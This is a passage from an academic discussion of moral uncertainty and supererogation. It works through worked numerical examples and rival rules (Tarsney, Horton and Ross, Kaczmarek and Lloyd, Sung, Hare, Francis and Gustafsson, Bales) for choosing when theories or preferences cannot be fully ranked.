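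| Common-sense ranking | Verdict of expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice is more choiceworthy | She must make the sacrifice |
| The two are equally choiceworthy | She must make the sacrifice |
| Refusing is more choiceworthy | She must do whichever has the higher expected value |

On the last reading, if her credence in the demanding theory is 0.2 and the sacrifice is 4.5 units better on that theory, the sacrifice has a weighted advantage of 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If refusing is 1 unit better on the common-sense theory, its weighted advantage is only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she must lose her legs. If refusing is 2 units better, its weighted advantage is 1.6, so she must keep them. She has a choice only if refusing is exactly 1.125 units better on the common-sense theory.

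None of the readings fits the common-sense theory well. Sung points out in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness* that if the sacrifice is more choiceworthy, even a person who is certain of the common-sense theory has to make it, although she is certain that it is optional. If the two options are equally choiceworthy, she is free to choose either while she is certain, but with even the smallest credence in the demanding theory, she has to make the sacrifice.

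Some defenders of expected choiceworthiness prefer the third reading because it lets a person's own interests count against a demanding theory. Sung shows that this goes too far, because if the bystander's interests are weighty enough to excuse her from the sacrifice, they are also weighty enough to forbid it. Likewise, if someone's own interests excuse her from donating a kidney that her sibling will die without, the rule also requires her to let her sibling die.

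### Tarsney's dominance argument

Some philosophers accept that uncertainty makes apparently optional sacrifices compulsory. Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, imagines someone choosing between a new television and a $500 donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. She is sure that donating is either obligatory or supererogatory, but doesn't know which. Tarsney concludes that rationality requires her to donate, even if she thinks the donation is probably supererogatory. His argument has three premises:

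- On every theory she takes seriously, she has at least as much reason, all things considered, to donate as to buy the television.
- On at least one of those theories, she has more reason to donate.
- If one option is at least as well supported as another on every theory, and better supported on some, it is irrational to choose the other.

The argument needs no exchange rate between theories, because no theory favours the television. It has the same structure as an argument Jacob Ross made in 2006 about nihilism, the view that nothing is better than anything else. Ross argued that a person who is 99 per cent sure of nihilism should still act on the remaining 1 per cent, since nihilism provides no reason against doing so.

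Most of the dispute is about the first premise. A donation could be better from the moral point of view but worse once the donor's own interests count. Tarsney accepts this for extreme sacrifices, but not for ordinary giving. We admire a person who gives away 5 per cent of her pay, and we don't think she was mistaken about what she had most reason to do.

The premise also fails if the options are on a par or impossible to compare. William MacAskill found that ignoring theories on which this is so, on the ground that they don't favour the television either, leads to cycles. Suppose a person has three options, O, P and Q, and some credence in each of three theories. On the first theory O is better than P, on the second P is better than Q, and on the third Q is better than O, while every other pair is incomparable. If she ignores the theories on which a pair is incomparable, she should choose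 O over P, P over Q and Q over O. Tarsney therefore applies dominance only where the theories that don't favour an option rank it equal to its rival.

He thinks parity misdescribes supererogation anyway. If giving and keeping were on a par, we should admire a prudent colleague who gives the minimum as much as the generous donor, or else suspect that the donor is foolish. Ordinarily we do neither. But this shows only that the donation is better in *some* respect that earns admiration. It could be morally better and still on a par with the television when we count all the reasons.

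Another objection is that the donor may doubt the dominance principle itself. Say she has a credence of 0.6 that people may always do what is best for themselves, provided they break no promise or similar constraint. Her credence in the dominance principle can then be at most 0.4, and it is odd to call her irrational for ignoring a principle she has reason to think false. Tarsney answers that some principles of rationality may apply to people whether or not they believe them. He also finds the permission implausible, because he takes it as a basic conceptual truth that rationality requires a person to do what she has most reason to do, given her beliefs.

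On the account Tarsney finds most plausible, someone who is *certain* that the donation is supererogatory can rationally buy the television because she has the power to set aside some of her reasons for donating, and she uses it by choosing the television. If she is certain that she has this power, she can be certain that her remaining reasons will favour whichever option she chooses. But if she has some credence in a stricter theory, she can be certain of this only if she donates, so she should donate.

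This makes freedom very fragile. A donor who is certain that giving is optional may buy the television, but a donor who is only 99.9 per cent certain may not, however small the possible wrong. Tarsney notes that the argument is also fragile in the opposite direction, because any credence in a theory that favours the television stops the dominance reasoning. He suggests that dominance may be a limiting case of a more general rule, such as maximising expected value. But such a rule must weigh the theories against each other, so it needs the exchange rate that the original argument did not require.

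The argument is more convincing about where to give. Tarsney's example is a philanthropist who donates $1,000,000 to an art museum every year but could fund life-saving health care in poor countries instead. She has already decided to give the money away, so the choice hardly affects her own interests. Someone who thinks that funding health care is at least as good on every theory she believes, and possibly obligatory, can offer little reason to choose the museum.

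### Several permissible preferences

On the permissible preference view, the donor may buy the television if some permissible preferences favour it. Suppose donating is 4 units better if it is obligatory. If it is supererogatory, she may prefer to donate, but she may also prefer the television by up to 2 units. If her credence that donating is obligatory is 0.2, the strongest permissible preference for the television gives it an expected advantage of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. She may therefore buy it even though she thinks donating might be obligatory, but she must donate once her credence in the obligation rises above one third.

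The permissible preference view escapes Tarsney's argument only if a supererogationist theory allows people to prefer the television, all things considered, on the supposition that the theory is true. If the theory simply ranks donating above the television, all her theories agree on that ranking, and a standard that requires preferences to respect such agreement rules out the television, so Tarsney's argument succeeds in full.

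The bystander's case works the same way. For illustration, each stranger's life counts as 1, and on the common-sense theory she may value her legs at anything from 0.5 to 10 lives. On the demanding theory she must value them at 0.5. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, keeping her legs has an expected utility of between 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.25. Saving the strangers has a utility of 5. Both options are permissible because each is best relative to some permissible preferences.

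But we can't explain why the sacrifice is *better* by saying that all permissible preferences rank it first, because some rank the other option first. On the analysis of value that Gert and Rabinowicz favour, the two options are on a par. That explains why the bystander has a choice, but not why we would admire her for losing her legs.

Horton and Ross write that their view solves the problem of supererogation. On their view, several options can be permissible because different options can come first on different morally permissible preferences. Neither their abstract nor the summary of the talk that ANU hosted ranks the permissible options from morally better to morally worse, so a defender of the view has to supply that ranking.

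The simplest way to rank acts is only by their effects on other people. The sacrifice is then better because it saves five lives, however much the bystander loses. Another possibility is to rank the permissible preferences themselves and call an option morally better if more admirable preferences favour it. This covers more cases, including the trustee's choice between a wetland and a clinic. She has nothing of her own at stake, but we might still admire some ways of caring about nature and people more than others.

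Both proposals use one standpoint to decide what is permissible and another to decide what is better. The philosopher Katie Steele, in a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, calls this the popular response to the paradox. She finds it illuminating but argues that it only pushes the paradox back a step. A critic can ask why the bystander may act on preferences that are worse than others she could have. This seems easier to answer than the same question about acts, since few people think morality requires people to care about strangers as much as about themselves. Someone who does think so will allow a much narrower range of preferences, so the rule will permit fewer acts that are not the best.

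### Saving nobody, one or two

In 2017, Joe Horton introduced a harder test that philosophers call the all or nothing problem. A building is collapsing with two people inside. A passer-by can stay out, sacrifice her arms to save one of them, or make the same sacrifice to save both. It seems permissible for her to stay out, because the sacrifice is so large. It also seems wrong to save only one, since she could save the other without sacrificing anything more. Yet saving one person is surely no worse than saving nobody.

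Suppose going in lowers her utility by 1, and let w be the value she puts on each life relative to that loss. The utilities are then 0 for staying out, w − 1 for saving one and 2w − 1 for saving two.

| Value of each life (w) | Stay out | Save one | Save two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Staying out is best when w is below 0.5, and saving two is best when w is above 0.5. Saving one is never best, because saving two is better by w whenever w is positive. So if the permissible values of w run from 0.3 to 2, she may stay out or save two, but she may not save just one.

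The calculation also explains why adding an option changes what she may do. When she can only stay out or save one, anyone with w above 1 prefers to save one, so that is permissible. When she can also save both, those people prefer that, and nobody with permissible preferences favours saving one, so saving one is no longer permissible. A rule that permits everything above a baseline of decency does not give this result, because if staying out clears the baseline, so does saving one.

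Doubt about how much strangers matter makes staying out harder to justify, though saving only one stranger is still never best. Suppose w must be 1 on a demanding theory and may be as low as 0.05 on a moderate one. If the passer-by has a credence of 0.4 in the demanding theory, the lowest permissible expected value of a life is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, and she may stay out. If her credence is 0.5, the lowest permissible value is 0.525, and she has to save both.

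Muñoz explains that the case looks paradoxical because the three judgements conflict with a principle many philosophers accept, that there is always more reason to do a permissible act than a wrong one. If that principle is right, the passer-by has more reason to let both die than to save one. Horton himself gives up the judgement that she may save nobody, at least if she is willing to make the sacrifice. Douglas Portmore denies that there is more moral reason to save one person than to save nobody. Jeff McMahan suggests that saving one may be wrong without being impermissible.

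Muñoz keeps all three judgements and rejects the principle. He distinguishes reasons from "prerogatives", which can justify an act but can't count towards requiring it. In his example, the reasons for saving nobody, one person and two people have strengths of 1, 5 and 10, and the passer-by has a prerogative of strength 10 to protect herself by doing nothing. Doing nothing has a total of 11, which is enough to justify it against the reasons of strength 10 for saving two. Saving one has only 5, so it is wrong, although there is more reason to do it than to do nothing.

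The permissible preference view fits this solution. Saving one is impermissible because no permissible preferences put it first, but this doesn't imply that it is worse than staying out. If moral betterness depends on what an act does for others, saving one is better. In *Better but Wrong*, Faraci (2025) argues that some apparent counterexamples to the claim that permissible acts are always morally better than impermissible ones conflict with it only given further theoretical commitments. But a defender of the permissible preference view doesn't need to save that claim, because the view never ranks impermissible options below permissible ones.

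Horton's earlier verdict fits the view less well. If the passer-by would give up her arms to save one person, her own w is at least 1, and her own preferences imply that she should save both. But someone else with permissible preferences could do nothing, so the moral version of the rule lets her do nothing too. The rule would yield Horton's verdict only if it limited her to preferences that match her actual willingness to make the sacrifice.

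### Reasons that justify without requiring

Kaczmarek and Lloyd still average across theories, but they average two quantities. *Requiring* strength is how strongly the reasons for an option count towards making it obligatory, and *justifying* strength is how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

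For the bystander, they use a common-sense theory based on Muñoz's work. In this theory, her rights over her body justify keeping her legs but never require her to keep them. They assume that she must sacrifice her legs only if at least ten people are in danger. With a credence of 0.5 in this theory and 0.5 in a demanding one, the strengths are as follows, with requiring strength first.

| Option | Common-sense theory | Demanding theory | Expected |
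|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 and 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 5.25 |
| Save the five | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Refusing is appropriate because 5.25 is more than 5, and saving the five is appropriate because 5 is more than 0.5. If eight people were in danger, she would have to save them, because the justification of 5.25 for refusing is less than 8. On the question of betterness, Kaczmarek and Lloyd call saving the five "super-appropriate", because the expected requiring reasons favour it.

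The figure of 5.25 is also the highest expected utility of refusing on the permissible preference view. This follows if a person may give each option any utility between its requiring strength and its justifying strength on each theory. The preferences most favorable to an option then give it the top of its range and every alternative the bottom of theirs. The option comes first on those preferences exactly when it passes Kaczmarek and Lloyd's test. The two rules therefore permit the same options whenever people may set the utility of each option independently.

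They differ when the same concern affects several options. Muñoz adds to Horton's case a promise to meet a friend at a café, taken from a puzzle by Frances Kamm. The passer-by can now do nothing, keep the promise, save one or save two. She may not do nothing when she could keep the promise, and she may not save one when she could save two. But she may do nothing rather than save two, and she may keep the promise rather than save one, or the reverse.

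No fixed pair of strengths for each option gives all these verdicts. The requiring strength of keeping the promise would have to exceed the justifying strength of doing nothing, which would have to be at least the requiring strength of saving two. The requiring strength of saving two would have to exceed the justifying strength of saving one, which would have to be at least the requiring strength of keeping the promise. The requiring strength of keeping the promise would then have to exceed itself. Utility functions do give all the verdicts if keeping the promise is worth 0.1, w may be anything from 0.3 to 2, and the other utilities are those already given for the building.

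Muñoz concludes that at least one of the factors behind right and wrong must be comparative, so that its strength depends on the alternative. Kaczmarek and Lloyd could adopt that idea and say that the passer-by's right to her arms justifies doing nothing only when compared with options in which she would lose them. The permissible preference view gets the same result without a special provision, because losing her arms lowers the utility of both rescues by the same amount.

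Both rules can be too permissive. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a person who is 99.9 per cent sure that nothing justifies a bad option, but has 0.1 per cent credence in a theory that gives the option a justifying strength of 100,000. The option's expected justification is then 100, which is enough to make it appropriate against an alternative with a requiring strength of 10. They reply that the option is still much worse than the alternative, and that the problem may be the person's unusual credences. A defender of the permissible preference view can also deny that it is permissible to prefer the option so strongly, just as they can limit the exchange rates for theories with enormous stakes.

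### Judging whole sets of options

Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, evaluate sets of options rather than individual options. This could preserve some freedom for the bystander, because a set containing only the sacrifice can be compared with one containing both the sacrifice and refusing. The larger set leaves her free to do something wrong if the demanding theory is true, but the smaller one takes away a choice she is entitled to if the common-sense theory is true.

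If her credence in the demanding theory is 0.2 and the wrong is 4.5 units, the larger set has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If being denied a rightful choice is a loss of 2 units, the smaller set has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The larger set is better, and she may choose either option from it. In the building case, she isn't entitled to save just one person under any theory she believes, so the best set would leave that option out.

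The result depends on how bad it is to lose a rightful choice. Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite Barry and Tomlin for the idea that taking away nearly all of a person's latitude whenever she is uncertain diminishes her moral status. That is some reason to count the loss as bad, but it doesn't show how bad, and someone who counts it as less than 1.125 units will still conclude that the sacrifice is required.

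A simpler rule would minimise expected wrongdoing and give no weight to lost choices. It always requires the bystander to make the sacrifice, since only refusing could be wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object with another case, in which two theories are equally likely. On the first, option A is far better supported than option B, but both are permissible. On the second, B is slightly better and A is slightly wrong. The rule requires B because only A could be wrong, even though the expected reasons strongly favour A.

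### Choosing how much your own interests count

Sung's solution is closest to the permissible preference view. She lets a person give her own interests full, partial or no weight when calculating expected choiceworthiness. An option is permissible if it is best at any of these weights. For example, the bystander might have a credence of 0.2 in the demanding theory, and her reasons to keep her legs might have a full weight of 2 units on the common-sense theory. The sacrifice is then best if she counts her interests at less than about 56 per cent of their full weight, and refusing is best if she counts them at more, so both are permissible.

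Sung can also say which permissible choice is better. On her view, an act is supererogatory under uncertainty if it ranks first only when the person gives her own interests much less than their full weight, and such acts are better for other people. Sung defends the choice of weights by appealing to a person's authority over her own interests. This gives Sung's rule a clear rationale but narrows its scope. The rule doesn't help the trustee, whose own interests are not at stake, while the permissible preference view may let her choose either the wetland or the clinic.

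Sung acknowledges that her rule still forbids some heroic acts. Suppose a woman can give up 6 units of her own well-being to give a stranger 5. She is almost certain of a common-sense theory on which this is supererogatory, but has a small credence in act utilitarianism, on which it is wrong because it lowers total well-being by 1. Even if she gives her own interests no weight, the common-sense theory treats the two options as equal, so her small credence in utilitarianism is enough for the rule to forbid the sacrifice.

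Sung replies in part that the woman should also have some credence in a selfless form of utilitarianism that ignores her own well-being. The sacrifice is worth +5 on that theory, so the sacrifice is permissible if her credence in the selfless theory is at least one fifth of her credence in ordinary utilitarianism. If the stranger would gain only 1 unit, her credence in the selfless theory would need to be at least five times her credence in the ordinary one. Sung thinks it is not so implausible to forbid such a wasteful sacrifice.

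The permissible preference view can permit the original sacrifice without the extra theory, if the moral standard lets people care more about others than about themselves. Suppose the common-sense theory permits her to count the stranger's good at 1.5 times her own. The sacrifice is then worth 5 × 1.5 − 6 = 1.5 on that theory. If her credence is 0.95 in common sense and 0.05 in act utilitarianism, the sacrifice has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 1, or about 1.4, so she may make it.

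## Values that are indeterminate or cannot be ranked

Most of the theories in the cases so far gave every option a definite value, and the difficulty was comparing values across theories. An indeterminate theory leaves some comparisons between options open even by its own standards. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses a woman with a bag of goods to donate. She can turn left to a charity shop that raises money for homeless people, or right to one that raises money for the arts. She may know exactly how much good the money would do in either place. But Williams, following John Broome, thinks there is no fact of the matter about how much art is worth one night of someone sleeping rough. It is then indeterminate which gift is better overall.

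Suppose that the bag would pay for either 10 nights of shelter or 30 hours of art classes. On a pluralist theory, a night of shelter is worth at least 2 hours of classes and at most 5, but no rate between 2 and 5 is the correct one. Measured in nights of shelter, the shelter gift is worth 10 and the arts gift is worth anything from 30/5 = 6 to 30/2 = 15. The donor has a credence of 0.8 in this theory and 0.2 in a relief theory, on which only suffering matters and art classes are worth nothing. The expected choiceworthiness of the arts gift is therefore 0.8 × v + 0.2 × 0, where v is the gift's value on the pluralist theory. This sum is undefined because the pluralist theory gives no single value for v, and it would still be undefined if the donor's credence in that theory were only 0.01.

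She could try using a midpoint. The middle rate is 3.5 hours per night, which makes the classes worth about 8.6 nights, so the shelter is better. But the middle of the range from 6 to 15 nights is 10.5, which makes the classes better. Nothing in the theory favours one midpoint over the other.

The pluralist theory gives no verdict on this choice, but it does on others. If the arts shop could pay for 60 hours of classes, the classes would be worth at least 12 nights, and the theory would definitely favour them. A donor who ignored the theory altogether would miss this, and one who ignored it only in choices where it gives no verdict could end up in the kind of cycle that MacAskill found.

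### A theory as a set of utility functions

The permissible preference view does not need the missing number. It represents the pluralist theory as a set of utility functions, one for each rate r from 2 to 5. The theory ranks two options if all of these functions agree on their order, and otherwise leaves the comparison open. Levi thinks that people's values have this form too. He calls it "extremely unrealistic" to suppose that people assign a single number to each consequence, but finds it realistic that they are committed to a set of permissible utility functions.

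Suppose that all the rates from 2 to 5 are morally permissible, and that both theories value a night of shelter equally, which fixes the exchange rate between them. The donor can then apply the rule as follows:

1. For each r, the shelter has a utility of 10 on both theories, and the classes have a utility of 30/r on the pluralist theory and 0 on the relief theory.
2. The expected utility of the shelter is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and that of the classes is 0.8 × 30/r = 24/r.
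3. The classes come first when r is below 2.4, and the shelter comes first when r is above 2.4.
4. Some permissible rates lie on each side of 2.4, so she may make either gift.

Her credences still matter, as the following table shows.

| Credence in the relief theory | Classes at r = 2 | Classes at r = 5 | Shelter | Permissible gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 10 | Either |
| 0.2 | 12 | 4.8 | 10 | Either |
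| 0.4 | 9 | 3.6 | 10 | Shelter only |

If her credence in the relief theory is above one third, no permissible rate is low enough to rank the classes first. So her doubts about the pluralist theory can settle a choice that the theory leaves open.

A critic might object that if no rate is correct, preferences that fit a rate of exactly 2 are mistaken. Rabinowicz's reply about the student's two careers also works here, since the donor can care about art to a particular degree without believing that everyone must care to the same degree.

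The critic could go further and say that the only permissible preferences have the same gaps as the theory. No single utility function represents preferences with gaps, so the rule, read literally, would leave the donor with no permissible option. Anyone who wants to allow for gaps should therefore apply the rule to the utility functions that would complete the incomplete preferences.

### Two boxes and a dollar

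Even a person with no doubts about evaluative theories can have gaps in her preferences, like the student who still didn't prefer law to music when the salary in law was slightly higher. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) says that this attitude may be a "tortured ambivalence". He uses his best-known case to ask how such a person should choose when she is also unsure about an ordinary fact.

Suppose a woman can win either a violin or a telescope. She can't rank them, even if one comes with an extra dollar. A fair coin toss decided which prize went in which of two closed boxes. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and she may take only one box.

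| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Violin | Telescope |
| Sweetened box | Telescope + $1 | Violin + $1 |

Let v and t be the utilities of the violin and the telescope, and suppose the dollar adds d to either. The plain box has an expected utility of 0.5v + 0.5t. The expected utility of the sweetened box is 0.5(t + d) + 0.5(v + d), which is 0.5v + 0.5t + d. If the violin is worth 10, the telescope 4 and the dollar 0.1, the boxes score 7 and 7.1, and the scores stay the same if we swap the values of the two prizes. Every coherent utility function that values the dollar therefore ranks the sweetened box first, so the permissible preference view requires her to take it.

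This calculation assumes that a prize has the same utility however the coin lands. Suppose a utility function valued the violin at 10 on heads and 4 on tails, and the telescope at 4 on heads and 10 on tails. The plain box would have an expected utility of 10, and the sweetened box only 4.1. A standard of permissibility has to exclude such functions to get the verdict. Excluding them seems reasonable, since the coin doesn't affect how good either prize is.

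Horton and Ross argue that the view also does better than its rivals under ordinary uncertainty, and Hare's case is a good test of that claim. The chooser knows what she cares about and is unsure only how a coin landed. A rule that needs a single utility function provides no guidance here. A rule that compares the boxes' contents separately for heads and for tails permits her to take either box. If she ought to take the dollar, the permissible preference view does better than both rules.

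Hare's own rule, which he calls prospectism, gives the same verdict. It permits an option if the option maximises expected utility on some coherent way of filling the gaps in the chooser's preferences. It differs from Horton and Ross's rule mainly in starting from the chooser's own preferences, as Levi's test does. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes refining Hare's rule based on the rankings that the whole set of these completions produces.

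### What she would prefer after looking

There is a simple argument that she may leave the dollar. If the coin landed heads, the sweetened box contains the telescope and a dollar, and she doesn't prefer those to the violin. If the coin landed tails, the box contains the violin and a dollar, and she doesn't prefer those to the telescope. So she can be certain that she wouldn't prefer the sweetened box after looking inside both, and it is hard to see why she must prefer it now.

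Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind this argument Statewise Maximality. Roughly, a person may lack a preference for one gamble over another if, however the facts turn out, she may lack a preference for the first one's outcome over the second's. This principle differs from the maximality test in the trustee's case, which permits options that no other option beats. That test also rejects the plain box, because the sweetened box has higher expected utility on every permissible utility function.

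Francis and Gustafsson defend a rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, which requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she likes better. Suppose one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it gives equal chances of $4 and $2, while the second gives equal chances of $3 and $1. Anyone who likes money should take the first. In Hare's case, the sweetened box offers the same two prizes as the other box, with the same chances, but adds a dollar to each. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for comparing gambles this way when some outcomes cannot be ranked.

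One defence of leaving the dollar is that a person may always defer to her fully informed self, who has no preference between the boxes. Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example of two bets. One pays a better prize on heads and a worse prize on tails, and the other does the reverse. Her informed self will certainly prefer one bet to the other, but she should be indifferent between them now. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Her informed self will certainly rank one of the bets above not betting, yet it may be irrational for her to bet. So she can't adopt every attitude she knows her informed self will have. A defender could restrict deference to cases where the informed self lacks a preference, but would then have to explain why lacking a preference deserves special treatment.

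The other defence is that choices between gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to. If the sweetened box can't give her an outcome she prefers, a rule that insists on it seems to have lost sight of its purpose. Francis and Gustafsson first consider a version of this idea on which a state of the world counts for neither gamble if she has no preference between their outcomes in that state. They show that it leads to a cycle. Consider three tickets in a lottery with three equally likely results:

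| Ticket | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Violin + $1 | Telescope | Violin |
| Q | Violin | Violin + $1 | Telescope |
| R | Telescope | Violin | Violin + $1 |

P gives her a better prize than Q on result 1, and she can't rank their prizes on results 2 and 3. If those two results count for neither ticket, she should prefer P to Q. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Q to R because of result 2, and R to P because of result 3. Yet all three tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

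The cycle refutes a requirement to prefer P to Q, but not a permission to leave the dollar. Ryan Doody accepts such a permission and rejects the requirement. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting a choice are also reasons for preferring it. This objection is less decisive than the cycle, since many philosophers think a reason can make a choice permissible without making the opposite choice irrational.

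Their second answer is stronger because it explains what the argument about outcomes leaves out. Suppose the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays $50,000 a year more, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. On heads, the plain option gives the legal career and the sweetened option gives the career in poetry plus a dollar a year. On tails, the careers are swapped, but the extra dollar still comes with the sweetened option. The sweetened option is more fulfilling on heads and less fulfilling on tails, by the same amount. It pays $49,999 less on heads and $50,001 more on tails. The two options therefore have equal expected fulfilment, but the sweetened option's expected pay is a dollar a year higher. She cares about fulfilment and pay, so she has a reason to take the sweetened option and no reason to refuse it, even though she can't rank the final outcomes.

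Francis and Gustafsson use a job offer to show how far this reasoning extends. A plain contract gives $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. A mystery contract has an even chance of giving $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. On average, the mystery contract gives $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values every dollar the same and every day of holiday the same should prefer the plain contract. She may prefer it even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the mystery contract's possible packages.

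The permissible preference view handles this case in the same way. Suppose she may value a day of holiday at anything from $1,000 to $4,000, and measure utility in thousands of dollars:

| Value of a day | Plain | 55 days | 5 days | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 195 | 155 | 205 | 180 |
| $2,000 | 230 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| $4,000 | 300 | 320 | 220 | 270 |

She could permissibly choose either of the two extreme packages over the plain contract if it were offered for certain. But she may not gamble on which package she gets by taking the mystery contract, because no value for a day of holiday would make that contract her first choice. Different preferences support the two packages, and nobody with either set of preferences would want the gamble.

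### An argument for taking the dollar

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that she must take the dollar. They assume that preferences are transitive and that a person comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. Economists call the second assumption the sure-thing principle.

Their argument uses a third outcome that is worse than both prizes in every way the person cares about. They use poison, with an apple and an orange as the prizes, but an empty box will do here. It seems clear that if she has an even chance of a violin or nothing, she should not care whether she gets the violin on heads or on tails. The same is true of a telescope or nothing. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

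| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violin | Telescope | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Telescope | Violin |
| 3 | Telescope | Nothing | Violin |
| 4 | Telescope | Violin | Nothing |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which state gives the violin and which gives nothing, so she should be indifferent between them. She should also be indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which differ only in which state gives the telescope and which gives nothing, and between gambles 3 and 4, which differ in the same way as gambles 1 and 2. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give nothing in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She should therefore be indifferent between getting a violin in state 1 and a telescope in state 2, and getting the reverse.

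She should therefore be indifferent between the plain box and a third box that holds the telescope on heads and the violin on tails. The sweetened box holds the same prize as the third box in each case, plus a dollar, so she must prefer it to the third box and, by transitivity, to the plain box.

A critic could object that being indifferent about when she gets the violin and when she gets nothing already assumes Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the assumption covers only outcomes she can fully compare, and that anyone who rejected it would have to give up almost all reasoning from probabilities. This reply seems right. The sure-thing principle is more open to objection, because people with Allais's pattern of preferences violate it. But Horton and Ross's rule requires preferences that a utility function can represent, so anyone who accepts the rule has accepted something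 very close to that principle.

It remains uncomfortable that a person must prefer one box even though she is sure to lose that preference when she opens both. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that some discomfort is inevitable, because no decision theory for people with unranked options can satisfy all of a few individually plausible constraints. Losing a preference after looking seems the least serious of the difficulties in Hare's case, since people often lose preferences when they learn more.

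### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Indeterminacy can affect what a person ought to do, as well as the values of options. Williams adapts a case from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson in which you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and then learn that Fred's policies are much better. In Williams's version, you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. If you must always keep your promises, you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised. You know all the relevant facts, but they don't settle whether you promised.

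Williams thinks such cases are hard to avoid. If someone promises her family not to work at the weekend, the borders of "work" and "weekend" become morally important. Another example is a series of acts in which someone takes slightly more blood from another person each time. The first act is clearly permissible and the last is clearly wrong, but it is hard to believe that a single drop makes the difference. Williams divides the possible responses into three families.

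One family of theories treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If it is indeterminate whether you made a promise, you still either did or didn't, and you should act as you would if you had forgotten what you said. This view is simple, but Williams notes that it seems odd to wonder or gather evidence about a question that you know has no answer. He also thinks Williamson's theory does not easily explain why moral concepts are stable, and he prefers a different theory in this family.

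A person who takes this approach has to decide whether her uncertainty concerns facts or values. Suppose an outcome has a value of 1 if a vague condition holds and 0 otherwise. The outcome is a borderline case, and she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. She can choose this outcome or an alternative with a value of 0.8. If her uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and she should take the alternative. If it is about values, Williams thinks it doesn't affect what she ought to do. On this view, she ought to choose the outcome if its value is 1 and the alternative if its value is 0, but she can't know which value it has.

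The permissible preference view takes both kinds of uncertainty into account, but the difference still matters because exchange rates apply only to uncertainty about values. If an agent gives weights of w and 1 − w to the two hypotheses about value, the outcome has an expected utility of 0.5w and the alternative has an expected utility of 0.4. The outcome is better only if w is above 0.8. If the permissible weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the alternative is better at all of them, so she must take it.

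Another family of theories uses a nonclassical logic, and can sometimes prevent indeterminacy from affecting what a person ought to do. A moral rule might also do this directly. For example, the duty to keep promises might give way when it is borderline whether anyone promised, in which case you should vote for Fred. Williams thinks that such rules can't deal with every case, and that nonclassical theories often give unwelcome results in the remaining ones.

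The last family keeps classical logic and considers the different ways of making a vague word precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. You promised on some sharpenings of "promise" but not on others. Williams's *Decision making under indeterminacy* develops an approach of this kind, modelled on imprecise credences, where a set of probability functions represents a person's state of mind. This family is the closest of the three to the permissible preference view, since each sharpening of a theory can supply a utility function.

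### Bales's counterexample

An option is indeterminately permissible if it is permissible on some sharpenings and impermissible on others. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, asks when a person should regard such an option as worth choosing, and rejects two simple answers. On the answer he calls Conservative, there is no fact of the matter. On the one he calls Liberal, which he attributes to Williams, she should choose a definitely permissible option if there is one, and otherwise may choose any indeterminately permissible option.

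His counterexample uses a cabinet from Williams's work. Alice enters the cabinet and a person called After-Alice comes out, but it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alice wants money for herself and doesn't care about money for strangers. She hates her brother Bob, but family feeling would make her glad to see him receive money if she were there to watch. She has three options:

| Option | If After-Alice is Alice | If After-Alice is someone else |
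|---|---|---|
| Generous: Bob gets $100,000 as After-Alice watches | Best | Worst |
| Wealth: After-Alice gets $20,000 | Second | Tied for best |
| Pittance: After-Alice gets $1 | Worst | Tied for best |

Each option is best or tied for best on one sharpening but not on the other, so all three are indeterminately permissible. Under Liberal, Alice may therefore choose Pittance, and under Conservative, there is no fact about whether she should. Bales finds both answers absurd, because Wealth is better than Pittance on one sharpening and no worse on the other. He concludes that an option is not worth choosing if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

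The permissible preference view has the same fault when read literally, since Pittance ties for first place on one of the utility functions. The trustee faced this problem with the project that poisons a well, and the same remedies work here. Bradley's filter removes Pittance because Wealth is sometimes better and never worse. Excluding weights of 0 also removes it, because Wealth beats Pittance whenever the possibility that After-Alice is Alice has a weight above 0.

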